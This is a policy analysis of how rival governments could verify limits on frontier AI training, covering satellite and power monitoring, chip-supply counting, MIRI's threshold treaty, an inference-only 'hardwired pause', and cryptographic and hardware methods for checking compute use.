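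Egel and Vaynman reply that states don't need to trust each other, only to believe that the other side also sees a benefit in the deal. When Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty, relations were tense and the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 ABM Treaty with a large radar station at Krasnoyarsk. Egel and Vaynman think a treaty may be worth keeping even after a violation if it still provides useful information. Flights under the Open Skies Treaty helped the United States respond to Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, years after Washington had begun to doubt Russian compliance.

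The historical record suggests that rival states can sometimes agree on a limit, but it also supports Trachtenberg's warning about motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that states often negotiate in order to compete, and gives the example of the United States and Britain, which imposed a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in naval strength between the wars. A government's willingness to negotiate over AI would therefore be weak evidence that it wanted mutual restraint. Trachtenberg's argument would be decisive if either Washington or Beijing wanted to win the AI race outright, but not if both wanted a limit on one shared danger.

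The United States and China would have less experience to draw on than Washington and Moscow had. The two countries have never had a bilateral arms treaty with inspections, and neither government has long-standing teams that know how the other's inspectors work.

### From warheads to training runs

AI chips are the part of AI development that most resembles a weapon or its materials. They are physical objects that come from a small number of advanced factories, so inspectors could compare production with declared stocks, much as the IAEA did with South African uranium. The comparison would be harder, because companies buy and sell chips in very large numbers and replace them every few years. Training itself is much less like a weapon:

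| | Warhead or missile | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | An object that changes little between visits | An activity that may be over before they arrive |
| Standard for comparison | A warhead from a deployed missile | No common one, because permitted runs differ |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Almost none | Most AI services |
| Evidence that a banned item is gone | Inspectors can watch its destruction | Deleting one copy of a model does not rule out others |

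The warhead method cannot be copied directly because there is no standard training run to compare others against. Inspectors can check whether two warheads are the same, but to verify a compute limit they must measure how large a run was, and two lawful runs may have little in common. Developers also change their methods from one model to the next, so inspectors would have to agree on new procedures much more often than for a warhead design that stays in service for decades.

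The random choice is easier to transfer to AI. Marleau and colleagues consider it one of the most valuable parts of the 2014 proposal and note that it does not depend on the type of detector. A developer could commit to a set of records before learning which ones inspectors would check, so it could not prepare false answers for only those. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies a related idea to warhead inventories. Its prototype tracks warheads while keeping operational data secret, using zero-knowledge proofs and cryptographic commitments, which fix a record without revealing it. Similar tools could in principle produce proofs about training, but a truthful record of one run would not show whether the developer had left out another.

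Similarly, even a perfect instrument for inspecting warheads can confirm that a declared object is a real warhead, but it cannot find one in an undeclared bunker. To look for hidden warheads, Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, intercepted communications and spies.

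## What a rival can see from outside

A government can begin checking a limit on AI development without anyone's permission. It can photograph data centres from space, estimate how much electricity they draw, follow shipments of chips, intercept messages and recruit people who work at the sites. In arms control, these methods are called national technical means. They expose some secrets, but the observed state loses those with or without an agreement. A limit that a rival could check this way would avoid most of the trade-off between transparency and security.

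Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Three depend on consent from the inspected state: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Two depend on rules for hardware makers, because the chips themselves would report their location or use. The other five need no permission:

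| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Mainly evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water | Capacity |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity entering a site | Masking the demand, building inside a power plant | Capacity, sometimes use |
| Customs data | Imports of chips and equipment | Making chips at home, using older ones | Capacity |
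| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Shell companies | Capacity |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and the work in them | Secrecy, a very small staff | Capacity and use |

Most of these methods have been used in other fields. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities, and private analysts have found new tunnels at China's Lop Nur test site in commercial images. The precedent for whistleblowing is less convincing. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which paid $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch. But that regulator could protect its informants, while a Chinese engineer who told Washington about a hidden cluster would risk a trial for espionage.

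The list omits signals interception, which both governments would certainly use and which is one of the few outside methods that could reveal what a cluster is computing. But a government may be unable to show anyone the evidence without exposing its methods, which makes it hard to confront a rival or let the rival explain.

The public record has improved since 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps one dataset of AI data centres and their construction timelines, updated on 5 October 2026, and another of who uses AI chips. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites both. Developers disclose less. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded open models as of May 2026. Among the notable laboratories, it could record only Zhipu AI as a user of Huawei's Ascend chips. IFP, an American think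 tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI development, presumably because it considers both weak at present.

### Seeing a data centre without knowing what it does

Power use is the best outside clue to what a cluster is doing. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips in pre-training have to wait for one another's results before each new step. Their electricity demand can therefore rise and fall together, in a pattern that serving customers rarely produces. But an operator can smooth out the pattern with batteries, or by giving chips pointless calculations to do while they wait.

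Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's workload from its power consumption if a state were trying to deceive the observer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, got very good results in the laboratory, but used a sensor on the chip's own power supply and an honest recording of permitted work for comparison, neither of which a rival outside the site has.

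A rival could hardly detect Anthropic's latest delay by satellite. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research continued. The data centres would look the same before and after, because their chips could stay busy with that research or with customers. Beijing could instead learn of the delay from Amodei's essay or from someone inside the company.

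A photograph of a data centre is evidence of a state's capacity to train AI models, but it doesn't show whether a forbidden training run is taking place there. Finding no large site anywhere is more informative, provided that such a run would need one.

### How large a hidden run would be

The number of operations one chip contributes to a run is its peak speed, times the share of that speed it achieves, times the length of the run. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs

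9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 160,000 of these chips. Each uses roughly 1.4 kW, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the site would draw about 225 MW. Nvidia's newer B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses roughly 2 kW, counted the same way.

| Training compute | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
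| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW | 71,000 | 140 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 3 MW |

Using the newer chip cuts the number of chips needed by more than half but the power needed by only a little over a third. Developers could reduce both further by using 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work.

The larger H100 site would use as much electricity as nearly 190,000 average American homes. Almost all of that energy becomes heat, enough to warm a river flowing at 54 cubic metres per second by one degree Celsius. A state could hide such a site from a casual observer, but probably not from an intelligence service looking for it. The smaller site could run on an ordinary industrial power connection, and a stream flowing at about one cubic metre per second could carry away its heat with the same one-degree rise.

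The largest training runs of 2026 belong with the first kind of site. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI probably trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. If those were B200s running at 40 per cent of their peak, the run used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Fithian thinks it would be very hard to disguise such a run as another use of the chips.

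A state could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with only 40,000 H100s and 56 MW if it took a year instead of 90 days, but its rival would have four times as long to notice.

### How the target shrinks

These sizes hold only for the training methods of the day. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use a historical estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Applied to a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, with runs of 90 days on H100s, that gives:

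| Years from now | Training compute needed | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 | 75 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 3 MW |

It takes about three and a half years to get from the first kind of site to the second. A threshold fixed at one number of operations permits more capable models every year, but lowering it to keep pace soon brings in sites that nobody can pick out from space. Progress also comes in jumps: Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

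In an open race this erosion matters less, because a model that was dangerous in 2026 may be ordinary by 2030. It matters much more under a pause, because the frontier stands still and a small hidden run can overtake everyone who complied. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that countries that comply with a pause still keep building data centres, which shortens the time a secret project would need to reach the frontier. In its model, an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

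A state can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it, because a model may give better answers if it reasons for longer or picks the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it does this extra work. The hidden training run would then need about 325 H100s instead of 32,000, although the state would need more chips afterwards to run the model. None of the regulatory thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews attaches any obligation to the compute used to run a model.

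Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, lets a state train without a large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to accept the inconvenience. The 160,000 H100s could then be split among 32 sites drawing 7 MW each. Training would be slower because the sites have to exchange results over longer distances, and 32 sites would need more staff, any of whom might reveal the run.

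Reinforcement learning makes a run easier to divide. Suppose 80 per cent of a run's operations go into copies of the model attempting tasks. Only 32,000 of the 160,000 chips would have to sit close together, drawing about 45 MW, and the rest could look like chips serving commercial customers. Those other chips would still need regular copies of the updated model, but this requires far less data traffic than pre-training.

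### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. The verifier estimates how many AI chips a state has obtained, subtracts those declared or broken, and treats the remainder as possible undeclared compute, which no monitoring covers.

AI chip production is easier to count than the output of most industries because a few companies control its main steps. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. AI chips are easiest to count at the packaging and memory stages. *Measured from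 the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90 per cent of the world's supply of each, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. At a processor factory, an observer would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger number of chips for phones and other computers.

A small error in the chip count could be enough to hide the smaller run. If a state has a million H100s and the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the state could have 50,000 undeclared chips. That is less than a third of what the larger run needs to finish in 90 days, but more than 15 times what the smaller one needs. To rule out the smaller run, the verifier's estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.3 per cent. If 3 per cent of chips failed each year, the state could also hide 30,000 by reporting working chips as broken, unless someone inspected the discarded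 chips.

American officials have a better chance of learning what China has bought abroad than Chinese officials have of learning what American companies have bought, because ASML, TSMC and most of the memory makers are in countries friendly to the United States. American officials know less about the chips that China makes itself. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI and still cannot make advanced chips without foreign components. If he is right, American officials can already put a fairly low ceiling on the size of a Chinese training run. Chinese officials cannot ask TSMC for its sales records, but they can learn about new American data centres from what companies tell investors and from applications for local building permits.

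A state could escape the count by making chips in a secret factory. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this infeasible today because a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* similarly describes data centres as easy to hide and chip factories as hard to hide. But if a dangerous training run needs fewer operations each year, older and simpler chips will eventually be enough, and a factory for those is easier to hide. The forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, which announces *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which no one can enforce the rules.

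### A treaty based on compute thresholds

A state that wants its rival to believe it can choose a limit that suits the rival's instruments, as Washington and Moscow did when they limited missile silos in SALT I. The most detailed attempt to do this for training compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. In MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The draft divides training runs by size:

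- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban would have covered some fairly modest models of 2025, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

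Satellites could not verify this threshold, because a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 325 H100s and less than half a megawatt. The draft therefore also requires any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, power use, informants and short-notice inspections, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. A group of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside a monitored facility, would pass 10²² FLOP after 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A state would have to link about 20 such groups to reach 10²⁴ in 90 days.

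The rule on where chips may be is the cleverest part of the draft because it lets outsiders use evidence of capacity, which is most of what they can get, as evidence of cheating. A rival that finds 5,000 chips in an unregistered warehouse doesn't have to work out what they were computing, since their presence is already a violation. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends the same approach, with monitored data centres for all large clusters and close tracking of chip production.

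Inside the registered facilities, however, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information. They reject relying on states to volunteer their chips, since Beijing and Washington would each assume that the other was hiding some.

The most serious objection is that research could reduce the computation needed to build a given capability. If the requirement fell threefold each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then build it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could check compliance through interviews, informants and intelligence. Inspectors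 would also look for unfamiliar methods in the runs they monitored.

That might work for well-known scientists at large companies. It would work much less well if AI models did the research, because the draft treaty lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that an AI system able to automate much of AI development would require controls on its use, which would be more invasive. Since they wrote in 2025, AI models have taken on more of this work. The research ban would be the hardest part of their treaty to carry out and counting chips the easiest, but the chip count would mean little without the ban.

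A state could also break the agreement openly. Its data centres would still be there, so it might finish a forbidden model before other countries could stop it. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories instead, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They rely on sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting a rogue project to deter violations.

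They also admit that neither government wants such a treaty yet and that the United States would lose its lead under one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The American lead is much shorter, so he wants an international deal, and he names MIRI's draft as one option. His argument explains why a worried American government would need China's agreement, but not why China would accept or how either country could be sure the other was complying.

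Another objection is that nobody can verify what a frontier model can do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* treats this as the decisive problem for a pause. The objection is weaker against MIRI's draft, which limits chips and computing operations, both of which people can count. But these counts are a poorer guide to danger when a dangerous capability needs less compute.

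### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that puts the limit on what chip factories make. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, summarise it for newspaper readers, and Mint carried the article in English. The researchers call their proposal a hardwired pause and think it could last ten years or more. It has four steps:

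1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. Factories make inference-only chips, which run finished models but are impractical for training new ones.
3. Governments find and register the training-capable chips that already exist, and check that nobody is training frontier models on them.
4. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.

To run a finished model, a chip only has to pass data forwards through the parameters. Training also requires it to calculate and store corrections to them, and an inference-only chip restricts those extra operations. The strictest version builds an approved model into the circuits. The company Taalas already makes chips that hold a model's weights in read-only memory, so the chip cannot change them, according to TrendForce (2026). Few buyers now want a chip that becomes obsolete with the next model, but a pause on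 new models would remove that drawback.

Under this limit, a rival has much less to find out about each data centre than under MIRI's thresholds. If a building contains only inference-only chips, a rival hardly needs to know what they are computing. It does need to know what the factories produce, so someone would have to take sample chips apart, which would reveal details of the chip but nothing about training methods. New factories are hard to equip in secret because shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes stopping production of new AI chips as simple, with fairly little monitoring of a few key suppliers.

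The proposal also has some value as a signal, because a state that fills its data centres with inference-only chips gives up training capacity, which matters more to a racing state than to a restrained one. It eases the *Clock* problem too, because the computing power that countries add during the pause is of little use for a secret training run.

Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic about such a census because chips are expensive and companies keep records when they make them, buy them or write them off. An American business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. That is good reason to think Washington could find American companies' chips, but it gives Beijing little reason to believe Washington's figures, or Washington to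 believe Beijing's, because a government that wanted to keep a secret cluster could arrange the tax records to match.

A long pause would also require slower progress in training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year for ten years, a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP at the start would take about 1.7 × 10²² at the end, and six H100s could train it in 90 days. If the compute fell by a factor of 1.5 each year instead, training the model in 90 days would still take about 5,600 H100s and 8 MW. Neither trend is likely to hold exactly for a decade, and researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably find improvements more slowly. But the whole case for a ten-year pause depends on that slowdown, and Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of the pause depend on the pace of efficiency gains.

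Some inference-only chips could also help a state cheat. A chip that can load new weights could run the attempts in reinforcement learning while a small hidden cluster calculated the corrections. A chip with one approved model built in would be far less useful, because its attempts would always come from the old model. This design is the safest against cheating but the least flexible for honest users, who would need new hardware for even a minor fix to the model. It could also give the owners of the approved models a monopoly, which Eichengreen and colleagues say regulation would have to prevent.

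China would have its own reasons to hesitate, because the companies that could enforce the pause are mostly in the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, and Beijing has spent years trying to stop depending on them. Wesley Holliday, another of the Berkeley researchers, told Nautilus that the paper studies only the case in which each country wants to pause if it can be confident that the other is pausing. Fithian adds that outsiders could slow a superpower that refused, but imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one.

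Even if two governments were willing to restrain AI development, for the first years most data centres would still contain chips that can train models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests stopgaps such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a partly trained model before anyone could save it. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around such measures, unless AI sped up their research. A rival cannot see from a satellite whether anyone has wiped a chip's memory, so during those years each government would need evidence from inside the other's data centres.

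## Proving how chips were used without revealing the run

A data centre can give a rival evidence of how its chips were used without letting the rival read its files. The operator keeps a full record of what the chips did and seals it against later changes. Both sides then check randomly chosen parts of the record under conditions that show the verifier only the result of the check. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use some of the equipment needed, but nobody has yet combined the pieces into a system that could withstand a government determined to cheat.

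### Sealing the record

A cryptographic commitment binds a prover to the contents of a file without revealing them. The prover runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, then gives the verifier the hash and keeps the file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash. If the prover later produces the file, the verifier can confirm that it is the original by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash received earlier. If a file is short or easy to guess, the prover has to add a secret random number before hashing it, because the verifier could otherwise hash likely guesses until one matched.

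A commitment prevents the prover from changing its claim later, but the claim may have been false from the start. The verifier therefore also needs evidence from the hardware.

One source of evidence is attestation, a signed statement by a hardware device about what it is or what it has computed. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts a job, it hashes the code and signs the hash with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Some AI chips already do this as part of "confidential computing", which also keeps data hidden from other users of the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that would confirm that a model came from particular code and data. Developers have already released a limited version.

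Attestation is only as reliable as the chip's protection against its owner, who has physical possession of it. Security researchers generally believe that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine that protection. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security features. Software updates can fix some such flaws, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip.

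A network tap avoids this problem by collecting evidence with a separate device attached to the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device hashes everything that goes in or out and sends the verifier only the hashes. A piece of fused glass fibre splits the light carrying them, so the prover gets an identical copy and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side can then control the result, and neither has to trust the other's processors.

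This tap is meant to keep results from leaving the data centre unrecorded. It does not stop secret work inside, but a hidden model is of little use if neither the model nor its answers can get out.

### Running parts of the work again

Most current proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out a way for governments that distrust each other to verify limits on large training runs. At random moments, software built into each chip would hash the part of the model in the chip's memory and store the hash. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, check those chips for tampering, and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each hash.

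Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90 per cent chance of finding one that took part in a forbidden run. If a state owned 10 million H100s and the run took 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to examine about 6,000 chips a year. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the number rises to about 77,000. Assuming chips three times as fast, which would let a state use fewer of them, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year worldwide. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a hash from the first half of a run would not show that the developer had exceeded the limit.

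Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit adapted proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for proving who trained a model. The verifier picks two saved copies of the model, repeats the training between them, and accepts the transcript if the result is close enough to the later copy. It has to tolerate small differences because chips round their calculations, which makes even honest repetitions slowly diverge.

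Other researchers soon forged transcripts that passed the original test. A state would be a more dangerous forger than those Jia and colleagues considered, because it would know the true transcript and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. In 2023 Choi and colleagues developed further tests, called proof-of-training-data, which Baker and colleagues cite as a way to expose forgeries. Shavit also suggested two rules to make forgery harder. Developers would have to start every run from random values produced by an agreed formula, so they could not report one long run as several short ones. They would also have to commit to their data and settings before they began.

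The second rule does not fit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the rule to cover this. The gap was modest in 2023 but is serious now that developers put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies partial repetition to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A customer picks blocks of the work and repeats them inside a protected area of a processor, allowing for rounding differences. But the method is for customers checking on an AI company, which has far fewer means of deception than a state.

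Someone also has to provide the computers for the repetition. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, where the developer could load its data without the verifier seeing it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. A third option is to put the facility inside the prover's data centre, so that confidential files never leave the site.

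### From a sealed record to a yes or no

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, uses that third option and describes how a job moves through the whole system. The facility contains at least three sets of computers: one the prover trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. The steps below apply the procedure to a compute threshold.

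| Step | What the verifier learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Taps hash the traffic while the data centre works, and both sides store the hashes | When data moved, and roughly how much | The data |
| 2. The prover keeps the original data and lists which hashes belong to which job | Broad labels such as "file transfer", if the prover shares them | The code and content of each job |
| 3. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link | Nothing new | The whole record |
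| 4. The prover loads the matching data into the facility, where the computers hash it again | Only whether anything is missing or altered | The data |
| 5. The computers repeat the work with the settings the prover declared | Nothing yet | The model, data and settings |
| 6. They apply the agreed rule, such as a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing yet | The size and purpose of the run |
| 7. They compare verdicts and release one only if they agree | Yes, or no with the hashes of the suspect data | Everything else |

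The sixth step requires more than the chosen segment, because a few minutes of training look much the same in a small run as in a large one. The prover's transcript must link that segment to the ones before it, back to the random values at the start of the run.

The prover fails a check if it cannot produce the original data or if the data does not match its hash. If the repetition gives a different result, the prover may have lied, but a technical fault or an error in the declared settings could also be the cause. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the facility and the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya's draft does not specify how, although a treaty could easily break down at this point.

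### How many checks are enough

Suppose the prover divides its record into equal segments of chip time, and a check always exposes a false segment. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier picks n at random, it misses all the false ones with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ:

1% false, 300 checks: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

0.1% false, 3,000 checks: 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a fraction p of the segments are false, the verifier needs roughly 3/p checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, however long the record is. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar figure for their tap, with 3,200 checks having a 96 per cent chance of exposing 0.1 per cent misreporting.

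Whether 0.1 per cent is a small enough error depends on how many chips the state has. A million H100s working all year can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, so even a tiny share of their record could hide a large run:

| Hidden run | Share of the year's record | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.8% | 380 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.08% | 3,800 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.008% | 38,000 |

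These numbers are manageable if each check takes little computation. Checking a model's answers to customers takes little, because each answer is a small separate job. Checking training takes much more, because each step depends on the one before and involves the whole model. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model in 100,000 steps and saves a copy every 100 steps. That gives 1,000 segments, and 300 checks would repeat 30 per cent of the run. If the developer saved a copy every 10 steps, the same number of checks would repeat only 3 per cent, but the 10,000 copies would need about 120 petabytes of storage. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even 3 per cent would occupy nearly 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Cankaya's draft describes a facility that might be as small as three server racks, which could check answers but not training on this scale.

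More checks also mean more false alarms. If an honest segment fails one time in a thousand, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. In the earlier example of two restrained states, a monitor was inadequate if more than one in six of its reports on an honest rival were false alarms. To stay within that limit over 3,000 checks, an honest segment could fail no more than about six times in 100,000. Repeating a failed check on another machine would help, because a false record should fail again but a random fault should disappear. Repetition would not help if a software difference affected every repeat in the same way.

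The computers therefore have to reproduce honest work almost perfectly. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that developers would have to control their whole software system, including other companies' parts, and retest it after every update. Cankaya replied that models already give identical answers if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and that the code for running DeepSeek's V4 model is fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for answering requests but not for training. Cankaya also treats these as different problems and suggests starting with answering requests, while relying on tests of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. The most developed version of the system therefore does not yet cover training, which is the activity that a limit on training runs would restrict.

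### Proofs that need no shared facility

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the warhead tests, could replace the shared facility. The prover's own computers do the work and produce a proof that they followed the stated procedure on the committed data. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model gave a particular answer, proofs that a developer carried out each training step correctly, and proofs that the training had some property, such as the promised privacy protection.

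Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. According to Cankaya's draft, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 fragments of text. The chip could do the pass itself in under half a second at 40 per cent of its peak speed, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long as the pass. At that ratio, a full proof of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about six million H100s for 90 days, while the run itself would take 3,200 H100s the same time.

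Proving training is harder still because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training takes longer, involves randomness and builds each step on the results of the last. The survey credits Garg and colleagues with defining zero-knowledge proofs of training and measuring which parts take the most computation. A later system, Kaizen, made it more practical to combine the proofs of many steps.

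Researchers have had more success with fine-tuning methods that leave most of the model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), producing the proof took about 17 seconds per step in the less demanding of two settings, or nearly two days for 10,000 steps. A laptop could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds. The method reduces computation by proving changes only to a small add-on, so it would not work for pre-training, which changes every parameter.

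Random sampling reduces the computation needed for proofs. Cankaya's draft describes a company with 200,000 chips that uses 100 of them to produce proofs about randomly chosen customer requests. With a 13-billion-parameter model, those 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of requests had broken the rules. With a model 100 times larger, the same chips could only rule out violation rates above about 0.3 per cent. These figures assume that a proof can reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, which is an unsolved problem.

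Another approach is to prove something about the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model and proves what score it gets on a given text, for example how well it predicts the next word. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, these proofs take the same amount of computation however many steps the training took. But they are less useful for showing restraint, because the score does not show how many operations produced the model, and a developer with a forbidden model could submit a weaker one.

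### Readiness and cost

The estimates below are for work that has mostly not started, so they do not say when anything will be ready.

| Tool | State of development | Stated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Available on some AI chips, but probably not secure against a state | Several years for new chips to make up much of the stock (Harack and colleagues) |
| Secure processor added beside a chip | Design | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
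| Network tap | Ordinary taps are on sale; the version for rival states is a design | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues); a small team for a few months to build a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Shared facility for repeating work | Design | A few years of serious effort for a whole system (Harack and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Works for fine-tuning and mid-sized models | About 17 seconds per fine-tuning step (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) |

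Taps are the quickest option because they work with existing chips. If governments relied on attestation and found a serious flaw, they might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Monitoring devices would be far cheaper, but a precise system might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Cankaya's draft sets a target price for the devices of less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

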